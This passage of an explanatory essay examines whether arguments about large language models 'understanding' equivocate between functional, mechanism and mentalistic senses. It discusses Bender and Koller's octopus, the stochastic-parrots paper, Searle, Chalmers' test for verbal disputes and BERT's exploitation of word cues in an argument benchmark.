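# Equivocation over "understanding" and "reasoning" in debates about large language models

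## What the words can mean, and what counts as equivocation

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent text on almost any subject, but researchers disagree about whether they understand any of it. In May and June 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed people in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). They asked respondents whether they agreed that some model trained only on text, given enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". Of those who took a side, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed. These percentages cover only respondents who had recently published at least two papers at the field's main venues, a group of 327 among the 480 people who completed the survey,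 though Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, report the split as one among all 480.

The two halves may not have disagreed about the same thing. Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined, since any definition would have begged the question or annoyed somebody, and told respondents to answer according to how they thought the field should use the word. Respondents who disagreed might therefore have been expressing a view about machines, about vocabulary, or about both. Other answers in the survey suggest that respondents used the word in several senses. Agreement rose to 67% when the statement concerned models that also had access to images and other non-text data. Only 36% thought that text-only tests could, even in principle, measure how well a model understands. So a fair number of respondents believed both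 that a model could learn to understand from text and that no text-only test could measure that understanding, which means they did not equate understanding with doing well on text. Many complained about the lack of a definition, but only 3 to 5% called any of these questions ill-posed.

The technical facts do not settle the dispute, because both sides accept them. A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers feed it text from the web and from books, hide part of a passage (often the next word), have the network predict what is missing, and adjust the numbers to make its predictions a little better. After enough repetitions, the network can continue almost any text it is given. Many developers then train it further, for instance on people's ratings of its answers, so that it responds more as users want. Some people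 conclude from this description that a language model obviously cannot understand, while others point out that predicting text well might take a good deal of understanding.

### Equivocation and three senses of "understand"

An argument equivocates when it seems valid only because a key word changes meaning between its steps. One example is "Feathers are light; nothing light is dark; so no feather is dark." The conclusion is false, since crows have dark feathers, but both premises sound true because "light" refers to weight in the first and colour in the second. If "light" refers to weight throughout, the second premise is plainly false. A reader can detect other equivocations the same way, by keeping to one meaning of the word and checking whether the premises are still believable.

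"Understand" has at least three relevant meanings, which a recipe can illustrate. In the *functional sense*, a cook understands the recipe if the cake comes out right, and still does when the quantities double or the shop has no buttermilk, regardless of how the cook manages it. In the *mechanism sense*, understanding depends on how the cook gets that result. One cook knows that the acid in buttermilk sets off the baking soda, and works out that milk with lemon juice will do instead. Another has memorised a long list of substitutions that happens to include buttermilk. Both cakes rise, but only the first cook understands the recipe in this sense. In the *mentalistic sense*, understanding requires a mind that believes the oven is hot, wants the cake to rise and knows what sour milk tastes like.

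A kitchen robot that relied on the list of substitutions would understand the recipe only in the functional sense, and only as far as the list covered. If it also had a working model of what happens in the batter, it would understand the recipe in the mechanism sense too, but whether it tastes or wants anything would remain an open question. A ten-year-old who longs for cake but forgets the flour has a mind that can taste and want things, but falls short in the functional sense.

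Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, make much the same distinctions under other names. They call accounts of understanding "ability-based" or "model-based", and treat conscious experience as a further requirement that one may add to either. They also list a requirement about history, on which a system understands strawberries only if its inner states trace back in some way to real strawberries. Their main example is a pair of programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of measurements, and EQUATION computes *d* = ½*gt*², which ignores air resistance. On one test LOOK-UP gets 83% right and EQUATION 76%. The imaginary Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode agree on every fact about both programs, but Dr Benchmark credits LOOK-UP with the deeper understanding and Dr Decode credits EQUATION. They disagree because Dr Benchmark takes the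 score to be at least part of what understanding consists in, while Dr Decode takes it only as evidence of understanding, and in this case misleading evidence. Wider testing could lead them to the same verdict, since LOOK-UP has no answer for a time that is missing from its table.

Some researchers doubt that the functional and mentalistic senses separate so neatly. Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023) argue in *Large Language Models* that understanding is an unobservable mental state that people attribute to one another based on behaviour, because this lets them predict what others will do without knowing any brain science. On this view, it would be reasonable to say that a model understands once saying so helps predict its behaviour in the same way. This is a plausible account of when people use the word, but it doesn't settle whether the model experiences anything, since the predictions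 can succeed either way. It does suggest why people slip so easily from one sense to the other. In humans, competent behaviour and a mind nearly always occur together, so everyday speech has had little need for two words.

### Two arguments, and what would repair them

Here is an argument in favour of machine understanding, stripped down:

1. The model passes the tests, so it understands.
2. It understands, so it grasps things as we do.

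The word changes meaning between the two lines. The first line is safe in the functional sense, in which understanding is just passing suitable tests. The second needs the mechanism sense or the mentalistic sense, because "as we do" refers to how people understand or what understanding is like for them. No single sense supports both lines, since the functional sense leaves the second unsupported and either of the others leaves the first unsupported.

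The opposing argument has the same fault, running the other way:

1. The model has no experience, so it does not understand.
2. It does not understand, so it cannot do the task.

Here "understand" has the mentalistic sense at the start and the functional sense at the end. The first line is irrelevant to what the model can do.

Either argument can be repaired with a *bridging claim*, a stated premise that links the two senses. The argument in favour might add that whatever passes these tests does so by the means that people use. The argument against might add that whatever lacks experience will fail the task. The conclusion then follows, and the argument can be stated without the word "understand". The bridging claim is about the world and may be false. Someone who openly states a false one has made a mistake but has not equivocated, and the right response is to look for evidence. Evidence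 against the first claim would be a *shortcut*, a pattern in the test data that gives the right answer without the ability the test is meant to measure. A single system that does the task, and that both sides agree has no experience, would refute the second.

*Do Zombies Understand?* (Goldstein and Stanovsky, 2024) recounts that researchers used chess as a stand-in for machine understanding for nearly fifty years, until engines came to outplay every human. Hardly anyone thinks those engines are conscious. Anyone who held that championship chess requires a conscious mind was wrong, but was not equivocating, because that claim openly connects the skill to consciousness. It can be harder to judge whether an argument contains a bridging claim like this when the author leaves it half-stated. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's argument about an octopus that imitates messages may be an example.

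### Chatbot Z

Goldstein and Stanovsky think the quarrel over language models comes down to consciousness, and they illustrate this with a thought experiment about a chatbot, Z, whose code, training data and internal numbers are all public. Z does nothing but arithmetic on its input. It excels on every existing language test and will excel on any future one, supposedly without any conscious experience. It is a chatbot version of the philosophers' zombie, a being physically identical to a person but with no inner life. Goldstein and Stanovsky ask whether Z understands.

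People who say that large language models understand are using what Goldstein and Stanovsky call *functional understanding*, which means performing a task at least as well as a human expert. People who say that the models don't understand require *conscious understanding*, which is functional understanding plus subjective experience. Because the second definition includes the first, a conscious beginner who performs worse than an expert meets neither. Goldstein and Stanovsky do not say which definition is correct, but they want researchers to say which one they mean.

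An obvious objection is that this leaves out the mechanism sense. Whether Z understands might depend on how it works, not on whether it is conscious. The objection goes back to the philosopher Ned Block. His *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that can hold a sensible conversation for an hour. The number of conversations that people can type in an hour is enormous but finite, so suppose a large team lists and stores all those in which one party's replies are sensible. When the human types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin that way, picks one at random and prints its next line, and so on until the hour is up. Its replies are as good as a person's, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers did all the thinking.

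Block expected the objection that he was merely giving "intelligent" a new meaning. He answered with the example of Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once and matches them by copying each one's moves to the other board. When people learn how Jones does it, they stop calling him a genius, and they do not feel that they have redefined anything. If that is right, the mechanism sense is already part of ordinary usage. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply, disputes Block's diagnosis and attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour, which would bring the case back under the functional sense.

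Goldstein and Stanovsky reply that their assumptions about Z rule out the objection. If Z relied on misleading patterns in its data, it would make mistakes where those patterns broke down, but they assume that Z gets nothing wrong that people get right. Z also cannot be a memorised list, because its memory is finite and human language allows infinitely many meaningful texts.

The point about memory does not rule out a list in principle. Z only has to succeed where people succeed, and people can read only a finite amount in a lifetime, so a finite list would be enough. Block also says that for a test of any given length, there is a list long enough to pass it. But the list would be too large to store. Ten acceptable choices at each of a hundred words make 10¹⁰⁰ strings, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, and Z runs on physical hardware. The reply therefore succeeds for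 Z, since perfect performance on every possible test would be very good evidence that a system was not working by lists or shortcuts.

No real system is in that position. A real model has passed a finite number of tests and failed others, and a program can do well on a finite test by using a list or a shortcut, as LOOK-UP's 83% shows. A critic who says "it only matched patterns" about a real model is making a claim about mechanism, which an engineer might check without any opinion about consciousness. Neither of Goldstein and Stanovsky's definitions covers this claim. They are right that some people who deny that machines understand are really talking about experience, but their suggestion that the question of consciousness underlies the whole debate depends on an imaginary case in which the question of mechanism has already been settled.

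Goldstein and Stanovsky also consider readers who find Z inconceivable because they believe consciousness plays a necessary role in understanding, and count this position as compatible with the view that understanding requires consciousness. It is better described as a bridging claim that a system without consciousness cannot get a perfect score, which someone who defines understanding by performance alone could also accept.

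### One proper sense, or a question without the word

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) would have seen little need for three senses of the word. He complained of "fancy footwork" around it and argued that clear cases are enough. He understood English, French less well, German even less well, and Chinese not at all. His car and his adding machine understood nothing. People do say that an automatic door "knows" when to open, but only as a metaphor that extends their own purposes to their tools. If the programs of his day understood stories only as the door understands its photoelectric cell, Searle wrote, "the issue would not be worth discussing". He thought it worth discussing because the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had claimed that computers have the same kind of cognition as people.

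Searle uses "understanding" in one sense throughout. In his best-known thought experiment, he imagines himself in a locked room, following English rules for answering strings of Chinese symbols with other strings. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. He infers that running a program is never enough for literal understanding. Many think this conclusion is false, and it may be, but he reaches it without equivocating, and he never concludes that the program will give bad answers. He also points out a shift in meaning in his opponents' argument that brains and computers do the same thing because both process information. He replies that if "processing information" includes knowing what the symbols stand for, computers don't do it, and if it doesn't, thermostats and rainstorms do it too.

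Searle is less convincing when he argues that "understanding" has only one proper sense. People clearly understand and adding machines clearly don't, but that doesn't settle what to say about a system that is neither and answers like a native speaker. A researcher who defines understanding as expert-level performance, and sticks to that definition, is using the word literally, in a narrower sense than Searle's. But the researcher cannot then offer results in that sense as support for Newell and Simon's claim.

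In *Verbal Disputes*, David Chalmers (2011) describes a way to test whether a dispute is verbal without first settling which usage is correct. He begins with an example from William James, in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them. The question is whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "go round" means passing from its north to its east, south and west, but not if it means getting behind it. Everyone agrees on who moved where, so once the two meanings are distinguished there is nothing left to argue about. Chalmers calls such a dispute verbal. His test is to ban the disputed word and its agreed synonyms, then look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the parties still disagree about and that was part of the original dispute. If there is one, the dispute was not wholly verbal; if there is none,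 it probably was.

One way to test whether two people from opposite halves of the 2022 survey really disagree is to have them argue without the words "understand", "comprehend" and "grasp". They could be asked whether a model trained only on text could answer a student's questions about an unfamiliar novel as well as a good teacher, whether it would do so by keeping track of the characters and events or by some shortcut, and whether it would experience anything. If they give the same answers to all such questions, they were disagreeing about a word, but if they disagree about the novel, they have a real disagreement and a better question than the one in the survey. Many disputes will be partly verbal and partly real, which Chalmers allows for.

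He also allows an exception, because some words may express ideas so basic that banning them leaves no other way to state the disagreement. "Conscious" is a plausible candidate. Two people who need that word, or a closely related one, to say what they dispute about a model's experience may still have a real disagreement.

Verbal questions can also matter in practice. Chalmers gives the example of "torture", since what a community agrees to call torture has serious consequences. The use of "understand" can have serious consequences too. Chen and colleagues observe that whether people accept a therapy chatbot may depend on what they take it to understand. Patients and regulators then need to know which sense of the word the developer had in mind, and withdrawing the word would not help them.

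When a word has two rival definitions, Chalmers suggests replacing it with numbered versions, and the same method works on a single argument. If "understands₁" is the functional sense and "understands₂" the mentalistic one, the argument that a model understands becomes "the model passes the tests, so it understands₁, so it understands₂." The numbering shows that the step from understands₁ to understands₂ needs a further premise, which anyone making the argument has to supply.

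## The octopus and the parrot: does the case against understanding change its meaning?

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) argue that a system trained only to predict text cannot learn what the text means. Most readers know the argument as a story about an octopus. Bender and Koller begin with a definition of understanding and end with a prediction about performance, so they have to connect two senses of the word.

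Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and chat by telegraph through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus, O, taps the cable. He knows no English and cannot see either island, but he is good at statistics and eventually learns to predict B's replies very accurately. Then he gets lonely, cuts the cable and answers A himself, pretending to be B.

At first he gets away with it, because A and B mostly swap news about their days, and a reply to small talk only has to fit the conversation. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it, and asks how B got on. O doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but he remembers that B often answered similarly worded messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so he sends that. A may well be satisfied, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks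 and begs for help turning them into a weapon. O has nothing useful to offer. Bender and Koller remark that he would fail the test here if the bear had not eaten A before she noticed.

### From a definition to a forecast

Bender and Koller use *form* to mean the observable side of language, such as marks, bytes or sounds. They define *meaning* as a relation, M ⊆ E × I, where E is the set of expressions and I is the set of communicative intents (what speakers want to achieve or convey). M contains each pair (*e*, *i*) in which people can use the expression *e* to evoke the intent *i*. For example, it pairs "Open the window!" with the wish that the listener open it. Understanding, in their definition, is retrieving *i* given *e*.

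Listeners work out what a speaker means from an expression's conventional meaning, which stays the same whenever people use it, but they also have to guess. In the lecture *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”*, Bender (2026) gives the example of someone who wonders aloud whether to take an umbrella and asks if it is raining. When the other person says yes, the first replies, "Oh, so you do think I should take my umbrella," and the other answers, "I didn't say that."

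This definition is closest to the mechanism sense, since it concerns the route from words to a response. The intents belong to a speaker with a mind, but nothing in the definition requires the listener to be conscious. With the definition in place, the argument runs:

1. Text alone carries too little information for a learner to work out M.
2. So a system trained only on text does not learn M, and does not understand.
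3. So its use of language will eventually diverge from that of someone who does understand, and it will fail a sensitive enough test.

The first two lines keep to the stipulated sense, while the third links understanding to performance, a claim Searle did not make. Bender and Koller argue for this link rather than treating it as obvious, which would have been equivocation. People constantly form new intents as their lives and surroundings change, so an octopus without meaning would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of message and reply.

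The reason is weaker than it looks, because it allows only two options, learning meaning or memorising replies. O does neither when he guesses that words found in similar contexts can stand in for each other. Goldstein and Stanovsky appeal to the same infinity for the opposite purpose, to rule out memorisation in chatbot Z. If learning meaning and memorising replies were the only options, a text-trained system that kept answering new messages well would have had to learn meaning.

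The bear example has another problem, which Bender and Koller note. The task calls for reasoning and creative thinking as well as a link between words and things, so O might fail for lack of ingenuity. They add two narrower cases to isolate the link. In one, a model learns from all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, without ever seeing a program's inputs and outputs, and then has to run a program. In the other, a model learns from English text and a separate set of photographs, and then has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller call these tests "ridiculous" to make the point that the training data leave out what the tests demand. But A can only type to O, so she could never catch him with a photograph, and any prediction that she will catch him has to rest on what he types back.

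### What became of the forecast

Bender and Koller tested the bear example on GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had released in 2019. Given a short plea for help, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" They then wrote a longer prompt in which a character named Robinson asks a survivalist what to do, and printed the first five continuations. In one, the advice was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. In another, it was to place the sticks over his head, after which his heart would stop and he would feel no fear. When they replaced the survivalist with Crocodile Dundee, the advice was to "hug it and die". They also asked GPT-2 to complete "Three plus five equals". It gave seven, six, ten and five, and once no number. They wrote that the sum was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text.

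The forecast about arithmetic failed almost at once. In 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3, a much larger model trained only to predict text, which could add two-digit numbers when given a few worked examples in its prompt. Current chatbots answer "eight", and they tell a person facing a bear to back away slowly instead of running, and to use the sticks to look bigger.

The bear advice is poor evidence by itself, because the web is full of advice about bears, which a model could be repeating. New problems make a better test. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, points out that models now reason at expert level in research mathematics, where nobody has already written down the answer. Bender and Koller cannot easily dismiss this as wordplay, since they describe arithmetic as an external world into which a system must interpret language.

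One explanation for these successes is that the bridging claim was false, and a system can keep giving good replies without retrieving anyone's intent. Bender and Koller considered a similar possibility for programs that learn to translate from separate collections of text in each language, with no translated examples. If these programs came to match the ones that do learn from translations, they wrote, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, or else show that accurate translation does not require understanding. Whenever a text-trained system masters a task, someone can give the second response and say that the task never needed meaning. But anyone who keeps doing this has given up the bridging claim, and can no longer use "it does not understand" as a warning that the system will fail.

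Another explanation is that the argument's first line is false because text carries more information about meaning than Bender and Koller thought. In *The Singleton Fallacy*, Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021) argue that if people's intentions affect what they write, a learner can pick up those effects from the writing. They accept that an octopus who had heard only A and B could not reply sensibly about sticks and bears, but ask whether such a reply would still be so unrealistic if he had spent some twenty years connected to a transatlantic internet cable. Bender and Koller had already replied that the amount of text is irrelevant, but the new cable also brings variety. The octopus would now have read about ropes, coconuts and bear attacks, and seen many people tell each other that they had been misunderstood. Test scores cannot show whether the first line or the bridging claim is false. To find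 out, researchers would have to test whether a model's replies depend on something inside it that tracks what the writer wants.

Perhaps the argument doesn't apply to current models at all. Bender and Koller exempt systems that also learn from labelled data, such as reading tests that mark how one passage relates to another, and they allow that a system might learn some meaning from text combined with images. Today's chatbots typically learn from images and people's ratings as well as text, so quoting the octopus against them takes the argument beyond its stated scope.

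That exemption does not save the forecast about sums, because GPT-3 had neither images nor ratings. Another concession might. Bender and Koller accept that a learner could get some of Java's meaning from the unit tests in public code, which are short checks that pair a program's inputs with the expected outputs, if its developers had equipped it to recognise them. Ordinary web text is full of similar material, including worked sums, questions with answers, and instructions followed by complaints that they didn't work. Counting this material as more than form might save the forecast, but it would also mean that hardly any real language model has ever learned from form alone. If the material is only form, then form was enough for arithmetic. Either way, the octopus thought experiment gives little reason to expect a real language model to fail.

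### "Door!"

Sahlgren and Carlsson object mainly to Bender and Koller's definition of understanding. They accuse the pair of the *singleton fallacy*, the assumption that a word names one uniform thing when it covers a family of related things. Suppose someone carrying a heavy load walks up to a door and calls out "door!" A bystander who answers "yes, it is" has understood the word but not the person. A second bystander opens the door. A third takes the load, which misreads the request but still meets the need. Sahlgren and Carlsson distinguish four kinds of understanding here: structural (using the word properly in text), referential (picking out a door), social (seeing what the speaker wants) and performative (carrying out the action). They think Bender and Koller's definition mainly covers the social kind.

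Bender and Koller had already answered this kind of objection. They wrote that "meaning" is notoriously hard to define, so they had chosen a working definition and made it as general as they could. Choosing and stating one sense of a word doesn't assume that it has no others, so the charge of a fallacy fails. The charge would be fairer against people who repeat the conclusion that language models don't learn meaning but leave out the definition.

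Sahlgren and Carlsson do find a weakness in the definition. They say that, by Bender and Koller's standard, a scripted chatbot that books restaurant tables would understand language more fully than a model with near-human scores in reading comprehension, because the chatbot can sort every reply into one of a few intents. Retrieving *i* from *e* is easy when the list of intents is short, and the definition does not specify how finely to divide them. This weakness is a good reason to want a better definition, but it is not evidence that anyone changed the meaning of a word.

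Sahlgren and Carlsson's own conclusion is harder to defend. They divide understanding into four kinds and say they see no theoretical reason why structural knowledge should not count as "real" understanding. If "real" means only "one of the four kinds", the conclusion follows from their own list, and Bender and Koller need not object. If it means the kind that Bender and Koller say language models lack, Sahlgren and Carlsson have to connect the structural kind to the social one.

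Sahlgren and Carlsson do offer a connection, borrowed from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Once a system's behaviour is complex enough, people will explain it best by saying that the system understands, and the question of whether it "truly" does becomes redundant. This openly stated bridging claim is much like van Dijk and colleagues' view. Their example is less helpful. They imagine a robot doorman that hears "door!", sees the boxes in the speaker's arms and opens the door. But the doorman has learned from images as well as text, its developers have trained it to recognise requests, and it can act. It has some of all four kinds of understanding, so the example cannot show that the structural kind is enough.

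Part of the trouble is that the meaning of "structural" widens during the paper. At first it describes knowledge of how words combine within language, and later it covers patterns across pictures, sounds and any other data. Sahlgren and Carlsson explain this change when they make it. Even so, their conclusion sounds like a defence of models trained only on text, while their strongest case is for a machine that can also see and move, and this mismatch is closer to equivocation than anything in the octopus argument.

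### The parrot

In the octopus story, the danger is that O will fail when A needs him. A year later, in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues wrote about what can go wrong when the imitation succeeds. They examined the risks of ever larger language models, including environmental costs, poorly documented training data and text that misleads readers. They described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probability, "without any reference to meaning". The word "stochastic" in the title means governed by chance.

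The paper's warning about misled readers applies even when a model's answers are good. People are used to text that somebody meant and can answer for, so they read a model's output the same way, although its coherence is, in the paper's word, "ersatz". More convincing text makes this mistake easier. The warning therefore does not rely on the octopus argument's third line, and showing that a model can do arithmetic does not refute the warning.

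The passage does make stronger claims when it denies that a language model writes with any intent to communicate, or draws on a model of the world or of what the reader is thinking. The stated reason is that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener, which the machine cannot do anyway. The artist Eryk Salvaggio (2026), who analyzes the passage sentence by sentence, raises the easy rebuttal that the web consists largely of people sharing their thoughts, and answers that the data preserve the form of the sharing but not the intent. Salvaggio has more difficulty with the claim about the reader's state of mind, since a whole industry now adjusts these systems to suit an imagined reader.

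The claim about a world model has a different problem. A system could keep track of which character in a novel has the key without any wish to tell anyone anything. Whether it does is a question about its mechanism, which the absence of listeners from the training data does not answer. The argument has a gap because the passage gives one reason for several claims that need separate support, but the meaning of each term stays the same.

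People who combine the two papers risk equivocating. In the octopus argument, the missing ability is retrieving *someone else's* intent, whereas in the parrot passage the model lacks an intent of its own. The inference "It has no communicative intent, so it cannot understand ours" conflates the two, and would need a further premise about why only a creature with purposes can recognise them.

Two of the 2021 authors returned to the subject in 2026. In the February lecture, Bender repeated that language models' "only input is form" and that the octopus learns only patterns in form. Her slide on the octopus omits the prediction that he will eventually fail, though a slide is too short to show that she changed her mind. Writing in an encyclopedia style in *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) warned that discussions of AI without working definitions risk incoherence, which is consistent with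 the approach she and Koller took in 2020.

Margaret Mitchell (not Melanie Mitchell, who surveyed the debate with Krakauer) signed the 2021 paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". In a blog post quoted in the LessWrong post *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, she distinguishes language models from the larger AI systems that companies build around them, and says the systems are not stochastic parrots. She also says the phrase was meant to expose the mistake of inferring intelligence from fluent language. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* questions whether that was the phrase's original purpose, but acknowledges that the 2021 paper warns about fluent text in the paragraph right after the phrase.

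### One phrase, several claims

Others have used the phrase much more freely. The online essay *In defense of stochastic parrots* uses it in the mentalistic sense, saying that models parrot because there is "no conscious living creature" in the server racks. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has said that the phrase captures something real, but his own objection is that models break down on unfamiliar problems, which is a claim about ability. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* finds seven claims behind the phrase and gives a verdict on each.

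| Name in the post | The claim | The post's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Markovian | The model only follows statistics about which words come next, with no meaningful internal states | False |
| Unreasoning | Whatever happens inside the model, it is not reasoning, even when the answers are right | Increasingly hard to defend |
| Optimization-artifact | Apparent reasoning is a surface pattern that will collapse on unfamiliar material | Weakening |
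| Frozen knowledge | The model cannot really revise its beliefs, because its internal numbers stay fixed after training | Fails |
| Social normative | The model cannot take responsibility for what it says, so it cannot take part in giving reasons | Survives, but concerns status rather than ability |
| Teleological | The model has no goals of its own | Dead, if the claim is open to evidence at all |
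| Spiritual | The model lacks consciousness, a soul or something similar | Beyond the reach of evidence about ability |

According to the post, critics who lose on one claim can move to another without admitting it. That would be equivocation if a single argument supported one claim but concluded another. The post does not quote anyone doing this. If two critics mean different things by the same phrase, that is not a fallacy, though it makes it hard to answer both at once.

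The post's first verdict also depends on what "Markov chain" means. In mathematics, it is any process whose next step depends only on a fixed stretch of what came before. A language model that picks each word using only a limited amount of preceding text fits this definition, however complex its internal workings are. The post refutes a narrower claim, that a model is just a table of word frequencies. One commenter doubts that the 2021 paper ever claimed this, since it describes big steps between early word-counting programs and modern models.

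Of the seven claims, the optimization-artifact version makes the clearest prediction, that models will fail on unfamiliar material, so test results bear on it most directly.

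## What test results show about understanding

Researchers compare language models on *benchmarks*, large sets of questions with known answers. Many have ambitious names. GLUE stands for General Language Understanding Evaluation, and other tests measure "reading comprehension" or "commonsense reasoning". When a model scores well, people can report that it understands language simply by repeating the test's name. Mitchell and Krakauer think the names reveal an assumption that a system needs humanlike understanding to do well.

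Bender and Koller had already made this complaint, with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, as one of their examples. Its developers wanted "a model that understands sentence relationships", so they trained it to judge whether one sentence follows another. Bender and Koller say that "understands" is a gross overclaim if it has its human meaning here, and that the developers should have defined it if it is a technical term.

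A writer can use "understanding" in either sense without equivocating. The writer equivocates when a high score justifies only the technical sense but the conclusion drawn from it needs the human one, such as that the model will grasp what a patient is worried about. That inference also needs the premise that nothing can do well on the test without understanding in the human sense.

### BERT and the word "not"

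The creators of the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, a benchmark, made a claim of this kind that turned out to be false. Each item in the benchmark consists of a claim, a reason for it, and two candidates for the unstated assumption that connects them. In one item that Mitchell and Krakauer quote, the claim is that felons should be allowed to vote, and the reason is that someone who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. The candidates are "Grand theft auto is a felony" and "Grand theft auto is not a felony". The first is correct because the reason supports the claim only if the car thief is a felon.

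Ivan Habernal and colleagues introduced the test in *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017). When they added reversed versions of the items to the training data, their neural networks did no better than guessing. They took this as evidence that nobody could solve the task "by simply looking at the occurring words or phrases".

BERT then did surprisingly well. In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) trained it 20 times on the benchmark's 1,210 training examples. Its best run scored 77%, compared with 50% for guessing. People without training averaged 80%, and trained people 91%. Niven and Kao were suspicious of this result because the items require knowledge of the world that nobody had supplied, such as what a monopoly is.

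Niven and Kao found that the wording of the candidates hinted at the correct answer. In 64% of items, just one of the two candidates contained the word "not", and that candidate was correct 61% of the time. In the item about felons, however, "not" appears in the wrong answer. Other common words, such as "is" and "do", were also useful cues. Niven and Kao then removed the claim and the reason and trained BERT on the two candidates alone, which left no argument to comprehend. Its best run still scored 71%. Adding back only the reason raised the best score by four points, and adding back only the claim raised it by two, so they concluded that cues in the wording accounted for the entire 77%. This sum is slightly imprecise, because it combines the best runs of separately trained models.

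Their stronger evidence comes from altered data. They gave every item a twin with the opposite claim, which makes the other candidate correct. One original item claims that Google is not a harmful monopoly, because people can choose not to use it. The correct assumption is that other search engines don't redirect to Google. The twin claims that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, and its correct assumption is that all other search engines do redirect to Google. Each candidate is now right once and wrong once, so its wording alone doesn't show whether it is correct. On these data, BERT's best run scored 53%, and its median was 50%.

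Niven and Kao conclude that "BERT has learned nothing about argument comprehension." For the model they trained, this is fair in both the mechanism sense and the functional sense, because BERT relied on a shortcut and failed when the claim was reversed. The mistaken assumption linking test success to understanding was that word patterns could not solve the task.

We can infer much less about later models from this result. BERT learned which words marked correct answers from labelled examples, whereas people now usually give a model a question without such examples, so it has less opportunity to learn a quirk of one dataset. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in this way on 46 tasks, including this one. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.556, out of a perfect 1, on the five tasks on reasoning about arguments. That average cannot be compared with BERT's 77%, because it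 combines choosing between two assumptions with harder tasks, such as sorting fallacies into 13 types. Ajjour and colleagues also list the original dataset as their source, although Niven and Kao had urged researchers to switch to the altered one. New experiments on a current model are needed to determine whether it uses shortcuts.

### Humanlike understanding and the "larger zoo"

Mitchell and Krakauer use BERT's collapse as a warning in their survey of the debate, which describes two camps. One holds that large language models truly understand language and can reason in a general way, though not yet as well as people. The other holds that they cannot understand, because they have "no experience or mental models of the world". Members of this second camp attribute their opponents' view to the Eliza effect, the human tendency to see a mind in any machine that talks a little like a person.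 (Eliza was a simple chatbot of the 1960s.)

The phrase "no experience or mental models" combines an objection about experience, which matters to the mentalistic sense, with one about models of the world, which matters to the mechanism sense. Mitchell and Krakauer illustrate the second camp's view with the word "tickle", which a language model can use without ever having felt a tickle. This example is about experience, and the language model might still have an accurate internal representation of who tickles whom and why people squirm.

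Mitchell and Krakauer use the mechanism sense in their own account of human understanding. People understand through concepts, which are internal models of things, situations and themselves that capture what causes what. They use these models to predict, draw analogies, and work out what would have happened if things had been different. The best models are compact. Astronomers moved from Ptolemy's circles upon circles to Kepler's ellipses, and then to Newton's gravity, which explained the planets' motion by a single cause. Mitchell and Krakauer wrote that language models had shown only "limited sparks" of such abilities. That judgement no longer fits language models that solve open problems in mathematics.

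They pose three questions about language models:

1. Is it a category error to speak of understanding, because the models link words only to other words and never to physical, social or mental experience?
2. Do the models form something like human concepts anyway, and do larger models form better ones?
3. If not, could their vast systems of correlations produce abilities equivalent to human understanding, or even new ones?

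Whether models form concepts is a question about mechanism, and whether correlations could do what concepts do is one about function. The category-error question is harder to classify because "mental experience" suggests the mentalistic sense, but a link between a word and a physical object could be a matter of mechanism.

Mitchell and Krakauer change their standard for understanding in the course of their article. When they discuss BERT, they contrast shortcuts with "humanlike understanding" and suspect that any test might contain correlations subtle enough to give a very large model a near-perfect score without such understanding. By the end, they suggest that success through correlations on such a scale could be a novel form of understanding, one of many in a "larger zoo of related concepts". Their examples are AlphaZero, which plays chess, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

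Mitchell and Krakauer widen the sense of "understanding" openly, so they are not equivocating. They usually write "humanlike" when they mean the narrower sense, and they ask whether "spurious" and "shortcut" would still be the right words for correlations that worked as well as concepts. But they do not say what qualifies a system as understanding in the wider sense. If successful prediction is enough, the wider sense is just the functional sense, and even LOOK-UP, Chen and colleagues' table of falling times, has a modest kind of understanding. If more is needed, Mitchell and Krakauer should say what AlphaZero has that the table lacks.

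### From failure to absence

Critics of language models often argue in the other direction, from a failed test to a lack of understanding. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, call this the *robustness strategy*. They compare it to the reasoning of a tutor whose student does well on the tutor's own arithmetic tests but only at the level of guessing on everyone else's. The tutor begins to suspect that the student has cheated or memorised the answers. Applied to a model, the argument runs:

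1. If the model has a certain capability, it should do well on every type of task for which that capability is enough.
2. It fails some task of this type.
3. So we should be less confident that it has the capability, which is no longer the best explanation of its successes.

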